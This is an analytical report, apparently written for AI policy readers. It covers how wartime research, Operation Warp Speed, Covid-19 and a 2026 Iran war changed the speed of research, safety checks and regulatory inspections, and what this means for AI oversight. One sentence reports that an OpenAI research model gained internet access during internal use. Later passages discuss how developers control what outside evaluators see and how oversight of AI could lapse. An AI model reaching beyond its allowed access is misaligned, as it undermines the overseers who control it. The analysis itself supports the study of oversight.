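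The emergency made the review of funding proposals stricter, but the people used in experiments had little protection. The medical committee introduced peer review on a scale new to medicine, with more than thirty expert panels grading proposals. It also paid for tests of malaria drugs and vaccines that no ethics board would now allow, some of them on prisoners and people in institutions.

### The Manhattan Project's safety record

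Research on atomic fission began as one of the OSRD's smaller programmes. When the Army took it over on 1 May 1943, the office had committed about $19 million to it, compared with $28 million for radar. The Army's Manhattan Project then spent about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, less than four years after Roosevelt told Bush to proceed in October 1941.

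Much of the bomb project's speed came from starting work on plants before knowing which methods would succeed. In May 1942 its leaders proposed pilot plants for all five candidate methods of producing bomb material, before anyone had shown that any of them would work at scale. The Army was already working on the plants when a team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction that December. The team's pile of uranium and graphite would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. In 1943 the project dropped two of the five methods, including the gas centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium.

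Researchers still carried out some safety checks despite this pressure. In the best-known case, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller raised the problem with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Bethe estimated that neither the temperature nor the pressure would be high enough for this to happen.

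Accounts differ on how certain it was that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew that ignition was impossible by the time Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the test. Physics Today gives a more cautious account, because nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin only wrote up the full argument a year after the test. They found that burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it. The ratio of energy lost to energy produced fell as low as about 1.6, but only at temperatures far beyond those of the bombs then under consideration. They still recommended further work.

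The physicists were right and had good reasons, but their reasoning depended on numbers nobody had measured, and no outsider could check it. The danger of this became clear in 1954, when weapon designers at Los Alamos overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium and their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb released about two and a half times the predicted energy.

Caution sometimes saved time. DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, insisted on about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had planned. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, a fission product that absorbs neutrons shut it down within hours. The engineers overcame the problem by adding fuel in the spare channels, without which the project would have lost months.

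The bomb project also skipped other checks. Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago work, let Fermi build the first reactor under the stands of a football field in the middle of the city, because a labour dispute had delayed construction at the intended site outside Chicago. Compton didn't ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse.

Secrecy also created dangers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, let people know only what they needed for their own jobs. As a result, staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing enriched uranium without knowing how little of it could start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that a visiting colleague noticed the hazard, and that the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had to press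 the Army to let Feynman explain the physics to the plant's engineers. The engineers then redesigned the plant. Within Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion among the scientists, which is probably one reason worries like Teller's got a hearing.

The best-known accidents at Los Alamos happened after the fighting had stopped, when scientists were still taking risks that the war had excused. On 21 August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium core, alone and at night, against the rules. He dropped one onto the core, setting off a burst of radiation that killed him 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell just above the same core, instead of the spacers meant to keep them apart. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The laboratory stopped doing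 such experiments by hand and switched to remote control only after his accident.

People outside the project had the least protection. The Army had monitoring teams and evacuation plans for the July 1945 bomb test, but it didn't warn the ranchers living nearby. It told the press that an ammunition store had blown up. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent.

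The checks that survived were mostly those that protected the project itself. A burning atmosphere, a failed reactor or an accident that wrecked the uranium plant would have kept the programme from reaching its goal, so its leaders had strong reason to investigate those risks. They had much less reason to worry about harm to a technician, a patient or a rancher. An AI laboratory under wartime pressure would probably look hard for faults that would make its model useless to the military, and less hard for risks to everyone else.

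The programme's leaders rushed because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany had mostly given up by 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he learned that there was no serious German programme, but hardly anyone else did. The work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the atomic bomb programme from the Army in January 1947. An early bill would have left the military with a larger role, and many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. The handover was only partial, because the Defense Department kept a nuclear agency of its own. *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947–1997*, DTRA's official history, acknowledges that historians can't always separate that agency's work from the commission's. The 1946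 act also made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret by default. In 1954 a new Atomic Energy Act opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the commission the job of both promoting the industry and regulating its safety. The United States had no separate nuclear safety regulator until 1975.

### Operation Warp Speed

In February 2020 the White House adviser Peter Navarro called for a Manhattan Project for vaccines. The programme that followed, Operation Warp Speed, aimed to develop, approve and deliver hundreds of millions of doses by the end of the year. The fastest vaccine development until then had taken four years. Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December.

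Drug companies usually test a vaccine in the laboratory and in animals, then in a few dozen people, then hundreds, then tens of thousands. They build most of the production capacity once they are fairly confident that they have something to sell. They finish each stage before starting the next because most candidates fail and the next stage costs much more. The companies that worked with Warp Speed overlapped these stages. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, reports that some ran animal studies at the same time as human trials or relied on data from similar vaccines. The companies still collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials.

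The government took on the financial risk that this created. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* records that the government signed production contracts for six vaccines between July and November 2020, before regulators had authorised any of them. If a vaccine failed its trial, the manufacturer would throw the doses away and the taxpayer would bear much of the loss. Warp Speed also backed four different vaccine technologies. If each of six candidates had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the probability that at least one would work would be 91% (1 − (2/3)⁶). Using different technologies makes it more reasonable to assume independence, because a shared flaw is less likely to make every candidate fail.

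This was expensive by the standards of medical research but cost far less than the pandemic. By April 2021, the agency that handled most of Warp Speed's money had signed $26.5 billion in Covid contracts, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. Congress had by then provided about $4 trillion for the wider response.

Vaccine developers still ran large trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and counted how many fell ill with Covid. The final analysis included 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, for an efficacy of 95%. The trial needed a set number of cases. Because there were more volunteers and the epidemic was widespread, the researchers reached that number sooner without lowering the standard of proof.

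Safety follow-up takes time, and the regulator insisted on it. In October 2020, despite White House objections, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. This made authorisation before the November presidential election practically impossible. The heads of nine drug companies had already publicly promised not to seek approval without results from a large trial.

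The pandemic alone did not guarantee this outcome. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after trials in just 76 people. The vaccine seems to have worked, but approving it so early was risky, and many Russians didn't trust it. In March 2020 the FDA itself had authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump was promoting, for hospitalised Covid patients on very little evidence. It withdrew the authorisation in June.

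Even a trial of this size can miss a rare side effect. In April 2021 American health authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after learning of six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. They were able to spot the cases because doctors were reporting problems and the agencies were reviewing the reports. Warp Speed is still the strongest counterexample to the idea that moving fast in an emergency must reduce safety, because it saved most of its time by spending more money and left the decisive trial unchanged.

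### When emergency research keeps its checks

Warp Speed benefited from a defined goal. Everyone involved knew what counted as success, and the FDA had published a minimum efficacy of 50% months before the results came in. The parts of the Covid response without such a target were far messier. Gross and Sampat describe a glut of hydroxychloroquine trials and the lack of any body to decide which questions about masks or school closures needed answers. They argue that the OSRD, with its wide portfolio and central coordination, would have been a better model for these problems than the Manhattan Project, a case they also make in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023).

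AI fits this condition poorly. A government can easily define a capability it wants, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. It is much harder to define what evidence would show that the resulting model is safe, and there is no equivalent of the placebo group in a vaccine trial. More testers and more compute can shorten an evaluation, but they can't settle what it should measure.

The FDA also had the legal authority to refuse requests from the White House and the companies. Nobody in the Manhattan Project had comparable authority, because the Army both ran the work and judged its risks. In late 2026, the AI laboratories control most of the checks on their own work, and a military programme might exempt them from some of the external ones.

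The FDA's authority carried weight partly because the vaccine trials were open to public scrutiny. The vaccine companies published their trial plans, and independent scientists discussed the results in a public meeting before the first authorisation. Warp Speed was secretive in other ways, and even Gross and Sampat could not establish how it set its priorities. But outsiders could check the evidence on safety, whereas the Manhattan Project kept its safety evidence secret. A crash AI programme with a military purpose would probably do the same.

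The analogy with vaccines has a more basic weakness. Untested doses harm nobody while they sit in a warehouse, so Warp Speed could manufacture vaccines before testing was complete. An AI model can cause trouble before its release, while its developers are still training it or using it internally, as OpenAI found when one of its research models gained access to the internet. A laboratory could still safely prepare data centres and customer support while evaluators test a model. But training the next model before anyone understands the last one is closer to the Manhattan Project's work at Chicago than to manufacturing vaccines early.

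Government money would also speed up AI research less than it sped up military research in 1941. The OSRD could redirect most of the country's best physicists because they were working on something else, and its budget was far larger than earlier research budgets. Most of the people best able to advance AI already work on it, and Anthropic alone spent about as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as the OSRD spent in the entire war, adjusted for inflation. More money would not quickly produce more chips while advanced packaging and memory are in short supply. The comparison with Bush's era is nevertheless popular in Washington. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) opens with Roosevelt's letter to Bush and includes a section on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up science.

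Penicillin may be a better guide than the bomb to how a government could help an industry that already has money. The drug companies paid for their own work on natural penicillin. The OSRD shared information among them and obtained waivers from antitrust law, and another wartime agency got them scarce equipment. Output rose from 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for about 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. However, some companies may have held back from building plants because they feared that the OSRD's parallel effort to make penicillin synthetically would succeed and leave the plants worthless.

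A government could similarly help AI laboratories, for example by letting them pool their methods or by giving them priority for chips and electricity. Pooling would speed up the whole field, but priority for chips would mostly move compute from one developer to another, which would concentrate AI development more than speed it up. The government could also exempt laboratories from safety rules. Exemptions cost the treasury nothing, so they may be tempting when more spending would no longer speed up development much.

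## The Covid-19 pandemic: chip shortages, AI research and suspended inspections

Covid-19 was the first large outside shock since today's older AI laboratories were founded. In 2020 it closed factories, sent office workers home and stopped officials from travelling to inspect drug plants, though a few things, including vaccine development, went faster. The pandemic did the laboratories little harm, and the low interest rates that followed helped them, but one of the regulators it disrupted was still catching up years later.

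### How the chip shortage arose

Carmakers closed their plants in March 2020 and, expecting a long slump, cancelled their chip orders. People working and studying at home bought laptops, webcams and game consoles, and cloud companies bought more servers. Chipmakers gave these customers the factory time the carmakers had given up. Car sales recovered within months, but when carmakers ordered chips again, the chip factories were full. A chip takes about three months to make and a new factory takes years to build, so spending more couldn't end the shortage quickly.

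The US Department of Commerce surveyed the industry and reported in January 2022 that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Demand was about 17% higher than in 2019, and fabs were running at more than 90% of capacity. With so little stock, a week's disruption at one supplier could stop an assembly line. In 2021, a winter storm cut off power to fabs in Texas in February, a fire damaged a fab in Japan in March, and summer lockdowns disrupted chip-packaging plants in Malaysia. Nervous buyers also ordered more than they needed, which lengthened the queue. Toyota had kept several months' supply in reserve since the 2011 earthquake and held out longer than its rivals, but it too cut its production plan for September 2021 by 40%.

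Goldman Sachs counted 169 industries affected by the chip shortage. Carmakers suffered most, and the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that they would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 because of it. The shortage eased for most electronics during 2022, as people bought fewer laptops, though carmakers still lacked some parts in 2023.

The chip shortage largely spared AI processors. The scarcest chips were cheap, older designs, such as the microcontrollers that run a car's windows and brakes, and few companies wanted to build new factories for them. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip of those years, on much newer production lines. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in the year to January 2021, partly because the company had bought a network equipment maker. It then rose to $10.6 billion the next year and $15.0 billion the year after.

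Meta said it had trouble getting GPUs, optical parts and construction materials for the cluster of 6,080 A100s it built during the pandemic, but it still went from first plans to a working machine in about a year and a half. Smaller research groups probably had a harder time, because many university teams trained their models on gaming cards, which were often available only from resellers at around twice the list price.

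The AI industry would be more exposed to a similar pandemic today. In 2020, AI accounted for a modest share of chip demand, and the worst shortages were in other sectors. AI companies now buy most of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so a lockdown that closed a packaging plant would directly disrupt their chip supply.

### AI research under lockdown

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, after a training run of about 3 × 10²³ operations. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, used about eight times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released the following March, used about 67 times as much as GPT-3. Training compute therefore grew about 4.4-fold a year between the two GPT releases. Epoch AI puts the trend for 2010 to 2024 at four to five times a year, and growth from GPT-4 to the largest models of early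 2025 was in the same range.

Training compute grew more slowly in the first two years of the pandemic, at about threefold a year from GPT-3 to PaLM, and GPT-4 then made up the difference. This slowdown is weak evidence of a pandemic effect, because record training runs come at irregular intervals. GPT-3 used no more compute than AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017. Any delay the pandemic caused to frontier training is too small to detect in a handful of models.

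Funding was easy to raise after the first few weeks of the pandemic. American share prices fell by a third in February and March 2020, but the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and the market was back at its old peak by August. Venture capital investment nearly doubled in 2021. Anthropic, founded that year, raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. Most of the second sum came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had grown rich in the same boom. Low interest rates can't have been essential, though, because Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI in January 2023, after the Federal Reserve had raised rates by more than four percentage points.

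AI researchers lost less time to lockdowns than most scientists did. In April 2020 the economist Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 scientists in the United States and Europe. Chemists, biologists and others who worked at a laboratory bench had lost 30% to 40% of their research time, while computer scientists and mathematicians were among those who had lost the least. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, moved online in 2020 and received about 40% more papers than in 2019.

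Remote work may have done harm that doesn't show up in the number of papers published. Researchers at Microsoft followed about 61,000 of its American employees through the first half of 2020 and found that they worked more within their existing groups and formed fewer ties across the company. If AI laboratories lost good ideas this way, the loss is hard to detect because the field still advanced enough to produce GPT-4 by the end of the period.

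### Drug inspectors who stopped travelling

Frontier AI had almost no oversight in 2020, so the pandemic's effect on it can't be measured, and older industries give better evidence. The FDA held Covid vaccines to full trials under Operation Warp Speed, but in March 2020 it stopped all but the most urgent inspections of the factories that make America's medicines. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) found that the FDA carried out three foreign inspections between then and 1 October, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the two previous years.

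GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) lists inspection totals by fiscal year. The US federal fiscal year starts in October, so the 2020 figures include five months from before the pandemic disrupted inspections.

| Fiscal year | Foreign inspections | Domestic inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

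FDA inspections in India, which has more plants supplying the American market than any other foreign country, fell from 305 in 2019 to 9 in 2021. The agency resumed normal operations in the United States in July 2021 and began to resume them abroad in March 2022.

By then the FDA had a backlog, which distorted its choice of plants to visit. The agency must visit any plant that has never had a routine inspection or has gone five years without one. Inspectors spend their remaining time on the plants that a statistical model scores as highest risk. For fiscal 2020 the FDA planned 1,500 routine inspections, 450 of them mandatory, which left 1,050 for high-risk plants. By fiscal 2022 mandatory visits made up more than 80% of the plan. If that plan also had 1,500 inspections, fewer than 300 would be left for high-risk plants.

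The backlog shrank slowly. Perrone and Forster (2024), in *Thousands of drug plants have gone uninspected by the FDA since 2019*, counted about 2,000 plants that inspectors had not revisited since before the pandemic, or 42% of the registered plants the FDA had inspected before May 2019. Staffing was a large part of the problem. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 drug investigators and lost the same number. Investigators are away from home for much of the year, and after the pandemic many other jobs let people work remotely. A new investigator typically needs two or three years of experience before inspecting a foreign plant alone, so hiring alone couldn't quickly bring inspections back to their earlier level.

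FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 1,248 inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 972 the year before, excluding inspections for new drug approvals. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* puts the comparable 2019 figure at more than 1,300, so the number of inspections had nearly recovered after six years. Almost all of the increase in fiscal 2025 was in the United States, while foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546. GAO's *FDA* (2026) still lists problems with recruiting, training and keeping staff.

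It is unclear how much harm the gap in inspections did. The share of inspections that found serious violations rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021, probably because inspectors were mostly visiting plants they already suspected, and the number of such findings didn't rise. In 2023 contaminated eyedrops from an Indian factory killed four Americans, but the factory had never registered with the FDA, so it might have escaped inspection in a normal year too. There is stronger evidence of harm at Intas, an Indian maker of cancer drugs, where inspectors on their first visit in almost three years found torn-up quality records in plastic bags and an employee pouring acid over documents in a bin. Intas later shut the plant, which caused a nationwide US shortage of the chemotherapy drug cisplatin. An earlier visit might have caught the problem while it was smaller.

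The FDA did much better with new drug applications, reviewing at least 90% of them on time. It avoided 50% to 60% of pre-approval inspections by using foreign regulators' reports and company records. Drug companies pay fees towards application reviews, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines. Routine inspections have no applicant waiting for the result, so they were much easier to postpone.

### Pollution rules and tired reactor operators

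On 26 March 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a policy relaxing enforcement, backdated to 13 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020). The EPA would not seek penalties for missed routine monitoring, sampling, laboratory analysis, training or reporting if the pandemic kept a company from complying, as a legal commentary on JD Supra explains. Wilner (2020) reports in *EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August* that the policy drew criticism from Democratic lawmakers, several states and the EPA's own inspector general because it at first had no clear end date. In late June the agency set an end date of 31 August, which it kept.

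The policy lasted only five months, but there is some evidence that it did damage. The economists Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson compared counties with many industrial polluters with other counties and found that air pollution rose in the first group after the policy began. They could measure this because public air monitors kept running. Where a factory's own measurements were the only record, the policy may have removed the evidence of whether it did harm.

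An outbreak in a control room could leave a nuclear reactor without enough licensed operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally limits plant staff to 72 hours of work in a week. According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 26 Work Hour Requirements*, the agency set out a process for temporary exemptions on 28 March 2020. Each plant had to apply and use other controls on fatigue. Staff at an exempt plant could work up to 86 hours in a week, with no more than 14 twelve-hour shifts in a row.

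Seven nuclear plants had work-hour exemptions by 23 April 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC grants work hour exemptions to nuclear plants* (2020). The NRC extended the exemption process beyond the end of 2020, and ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Issues More COVID-19 Related Regs Exemptions to Nuke Plants* (2021) lists three more plants that received work-hour exemptions in April 2021. In December 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, the NRC published notice of another exemption in its *Issuance of Exemption in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021).

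Nuclear inspections held up better than drug inspections. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* concluded that the agency had adapted its inspections successfully, and a 17-member team that the NRC set up to review its own performance also approved. The NRC had a large advantage because its resident inspectors are stationed at the plants and didn't need to fly there. The audit covered only inspections, so it doesn't show whether operators working longer hours made more mistakes.

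### What carries over to AI testing

Evaluators at METR or the AI Security Institute can test a model from home, so closed borders would hardly affect most of their work. The exceptions are work that must be done in person, such as trials of whether a model helps novices with laboratory biology, work on classified weapons questions in secure rooms, and any future inspections of data centres to check what is running there.

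Remote testing can leave a company in control of what inspectors see. When the FDA toured factories by live video, the company held the camera, and the agency could not require anyone to point it at a particular machine. It completed nine such tours in three years. Requests for documents worked better because companies had to comply. The agency sent about 700 to makers of hand sanitiser alone, after tests found toxic methanol in some products. But GAO's *Drug Safety* (2021) warned that such methods were not a comprehensive or long-term substitute for visits, and all ten investigators GAO later interviewed preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances.

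Even in normal times, outside evaluators of AI depend on what the developer shows them, as the FDA does on a video tour. The developer largely decides which version of a model they see, for how long and with which internal records. A developer with half its staff ill would have a defensible reason to offer less access, and few evaluators could insist on more.

Oversight can also lapse when the work doesn't require travel. In May 2020 the British data protection regulator paused an investigation into online advertising that it could have continued from home, saying it didn't want to put undue pressure on any industry. It resumed the investigation the following January. By contrast, when more than 60 companies and trade groups asked California to delay enforcing its new privacy law because of the pandemic, the state's attorney general refused and began enforcement in July 2020 as planned.

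If AI oversight followed the FDA's pattern, tests before a public release would be the most likely to continue, because the developer needs the results to launch. Checks on models already in use, or on models that a laboratory uses only internally, would be more likely to lapse because no launch depends on them. Relying on another country's testers may not help. The FDA used European inspectors' reports in place of its own, but those inspectors also cut their travel. American and British AI testers could likewise fall ill or be reassigned at the same time.

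A lapse in testing is more serious for AI than for drug factories because AI changes faster. A drug factory changes slowly enough that the FDA tolerates five years between routine visits. The length of task that AI agents can handle has recently grown tenfold a year, and at that pace it would grow a hundredfold during a two-year gap in testing. The NRC's arrangement looks like the better model for AI. Its inspectors are already on site, each company must apply for an exemption, and those that get one are still subject to a limit.

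### A much deadlier pandemic

Covid killed less than 1% of the people it infected in most countries, and most essential staff kept going to work. The biologist Kevin Esvelt has warned of a pandemic so contagious and lethal that such workers would stay at home, which could bring down food, water and power supplies. A severe pandemic that didn't cause such a collapse would arguably be unusually bad for AI safety, because AI development would continue at nearly its old pace with much less supervision. Installed chips and AI agents would keep running and human researchers could work from home, while ministers and officials would be fully occupied with the disease.

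This argument depends first on whether the power stays on. At the height of the Omicron wave in January 2022, about 6% of American workers were absent because they had Covid or were caring for someone who did. Before Covid, American planners had assumed that a severe influenza pandemic could keep 40% of staff away at its peak. Fear could push absences higher. In a 2005 survey of public health workers in Maryland, nearly half said they probably wouldn't report for duty in an influenza pandemic, although people are often braver than they expect.

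A control room must be staffed for all 168 hours of the week. If it has five crews and loses 40% of its staff, the remaining three crews can cover the week by working 56 hours each, which is within the normal American limit for reactors. If it loses 60%, the last two crews must work 84 hours each, just under the 86 hours that the NRC allowed during Covid for only two weeks at a time. Operators can also isolate together, as more than thirty employees of New York's grid operator did in spring 2020, when they lived at their control centres for weeks. A control room can therefore lose more staff than it first appears, but it has little slack once only two crews remain, because training a replacement reactor operator takes a year or more.

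Data centres need fewer people. In 2024 Meta described 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Unplanned faults interrupted the run 419 times, but only three required major intervention by staff, and software handled the rest. About half of the faults were in the GPUs or their memory. If each of those had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 8% of its chips in a year at that rate, but in practice many such chips work again after a restart. On the earlier estimates, losing a tenth of the stock each year adds only about a month to the delay from a chip shortage. A broken cooling system is a greater danger because it can stop a whole hall until a technician comes.

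The supply of new chips is more fragile. Fabs are largely automated, with filtered air and workers in masks and suits, and the memory maker YMTC kept its Wuhan factory running through the lockdown of early 2020. But packaging and testing plants use more labour, and some house migrant workers in shared dormitories. King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese chip-testing company, lost about a third of its output in June 2021 after an outbreak among such workers. Closed borders would also keep out the foreign engineers who service lithography machines. ASML guided some repairs by video headset during Covid, but still needed someone on site to do the work.

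If these problems cut chip deliveries to a tenth of normal for a year, AI laboratories would end the year seven to eleven months behind, according to the estimates given earlier. The claim that AI would barely slow down is plausible only if the fabs and packaging plants reopen within a few months.

A deadlier pandemic could also disrupt funding for AI development. GPT-3's final training run cost a few million dollars, which OpenAI could afford even during a market crash. AI development now depends on far larger sums, some of them borrowed. Governments rescued the markets in 2020, when most borrowers had survived and expected to return to work. They might not manage it again if a pandemic killed a tenth of those infected.

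Demand for automation would have the opposite effect. North American companies ordered nearly 40,000 robots in 2021, a record at the time and 28% more than in 2020. AI agents could spread much faster than robots because they need no installation crew. They could do much of the office work of people who are sick, but not physical repairs such as replacing a pump or a transformer. Running agents for new customers could also take chips away from research.

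Governments continued to make AI policy during Covid. The US Congress passed a national AI research law in January 2021, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act that April, only a few months later than first planned. Neither measure was urgent, however, and both institutions could meet by video. A deadlier virus would leave governments with fewer officials and distract those who remained. Governments would also want AI to design drugs and replace absent workers, so a minister who proposed slowing its development would have few allies. That could change if people believed an AI model had helped someone make the virus, but proving this could be even harder than finding the origin of Covid, which investigators still dispute.

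The argument is most convincing for a pandemic several times worse than Covid in which the power grid keeps working and factories reopen within months. In a much worse pandemic, AI development would slow sharply or stop along with everything else. Even then, oversight could take longer to recover than the laboratories. Their computers would still be in place, and a laboratory could restart training once it had power and a small staff. The FDA, despite having legal powers and a permanent budget, needed about six years to get its inspections almost back to normal after Covid, which was far milder.

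## The 2026 Iran war: energy, helium, Gulf money and damaged data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. The next day Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) normally passed through the strait, along with roughly a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. The AI industry had still been small when Covid hit, but by the time of this war it was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and was already short of memory chips.

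### Nine months of a closed strait

The war has paused at times but has not been settled. The two sides agreed a two-week ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the fighting, but were exchanging strikes again in July. That month President Trump reimposed a naval blockade of all Iranian ports (Tan, 2026, *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade*). By late November talks had stalled, and Iran was demanding an end to the blockade and sanctions before it would let ships through safely, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

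Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz has risen and fallen with the diplomacy. About 95 tankers and other commodity ships a day crossed the strait in February, and about 10 a day after Iran closed it. The June agreement raised the number to 36, and the renewed fighting cut it to about 15, according to Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint*. On 3 December 2026 the blockade was still in force and Iran was still reporting that tankers had hit mines, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

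These counts overstate the closure for oil because they omit ships that switch off their tracking transponders. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) describes how Gulf producers have kept exporting oil on such tankers. Far less gas has left the Gulf. Shell estimates that the war had removed 36 million tonnes of LNG from world supply by mid-September, according to MarineLink's *LNG Prices Projected to Spike; European Stocks Dwindle* (2026).

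Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published on 10 April, is the most detailed forecast of the war's effects on AI. It disclaims any expertise in war or oil. It predicts that if the strait stayed closed for many more months, AI chip production would probably continue, some data centres in Europe and Asia might become too expensive to build, and the largest direct effect might be on investment from the Gulf. The strait has stayed mostly closed since then, so the forecast can be fairly compared with what has happened.

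### Gas prices and the electricity bill

Few countries burn much oil for electricity, so the loss of gas mattered more for AI. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get about a third or more of their electricity from gas, and nearly all of that gas arrives by ship. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70% by April and later went much higher. In mid-October, LNG for immediate delivery to north Asia cost $29.30 per million British thermal units, almost triple the pre-war $10.40, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Asian Imports of LNG to Increase Despite Rising Costs* (2026).

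American gas prices hardly moved in the first weeks of the war. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not get more of it by paying more. The stable prices protected the American data centres that hold most of the world's AI compute, but not the factories that make the chips.

TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, this cost about $3 billion, roughly 3% of its revenue. TSMC's operating profit was 58.7% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Korean news report *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). If electricity still costs about 3% of revenue and its price tripled along with the price of gas, the bill would rise to 9% of revenue and the operating margin would fall to about 53%. The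 price of electricity would have to rise about twentyfold to eliminate the profit.

TSMC could also pass the higher cost of electricity on to its customers. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75%, so that $10,000 goes to its suppliers. Even if TSMC received all of that and spent 3% of it on electricity, the electricity used to make each chip would cost $300. Tripling the electricity price would add $600, or 1.5% of the chip's price.

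A tripling is also an extreme assumption. Fuel is only one part of the cost of electricity, and Taiwan's state-owned utility sells power at regulated prices. East Asia buys most of its gas on long-term contracts and only 14.5% of its imports on the spot market, where the price is $29.30. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimates that the region's LNG bill for 2026 will be 9.7% higher than it would have been without the war, compared with at least 18% for Europe, according to LNG Industry's *Global LNG importers to spend US$39 billion more in 2026* (2026).

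A power cut is a bigger threat to a fab than a high energy price, because an interruption can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in production. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to treat fabs as their most important industrial customers and ration other businesses first. Taiwan's government said a major gas-producing country, which it did not name, had promised it supplies. The gas shortage mainly hit buyers with less money or fewer contracts. Pakistan cut its purchases sharply, and Europe entered the winter with record-low stocks. By the beginning of December, Europeans were paying their largest premium over Asian buyers in four years, according to gCaptain's *US LNG Flowing to Europe as Premium Over Asia at Four-Year High* (2026).

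### Why planned data centres were more exposed than fabs

Data centres use far more electricity than the fabs that supply them. TSMC's electricity use averages a little under three gigawatts, while AI data centres already had a capacity of tens of gigawatts before the war. But an operator that has paid for its chips has little reason to switch them off when power becomes expensive. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the electricity for one H100 costs about $1,000 a year at American prices. The same chip can rent for more than $15,000 a year.

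A company that has not yet built its data centre also has to recover the cost of the chips and the building. The table shows the difference for a chip that earns $15,000 a year. The $12,500 for chips, building and other costs is an assumption, chosen to leave a modest profit at normal power prices.

| Per H100 per year | Normal power price | Power price triples |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $15,000 | $15,000 |
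| Electricity | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Left over if the data centre already exists | $14,000 | $12,000 |
| Chips, building and other costs | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Profit on a new project | $1,500 | –$500 |

The owner of the existing data centre keeps it running in both cases, while the investor in the new one cancels. In this example the total cost of the new project rises by about 15%. Epoch AI thought that an increase of 10% to 20% could stop some projects, especially at the smaller cloud companies, some of which already had shaky finances. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs are better placed than such a project because they are already built and TSMC's profit margin is much wider.

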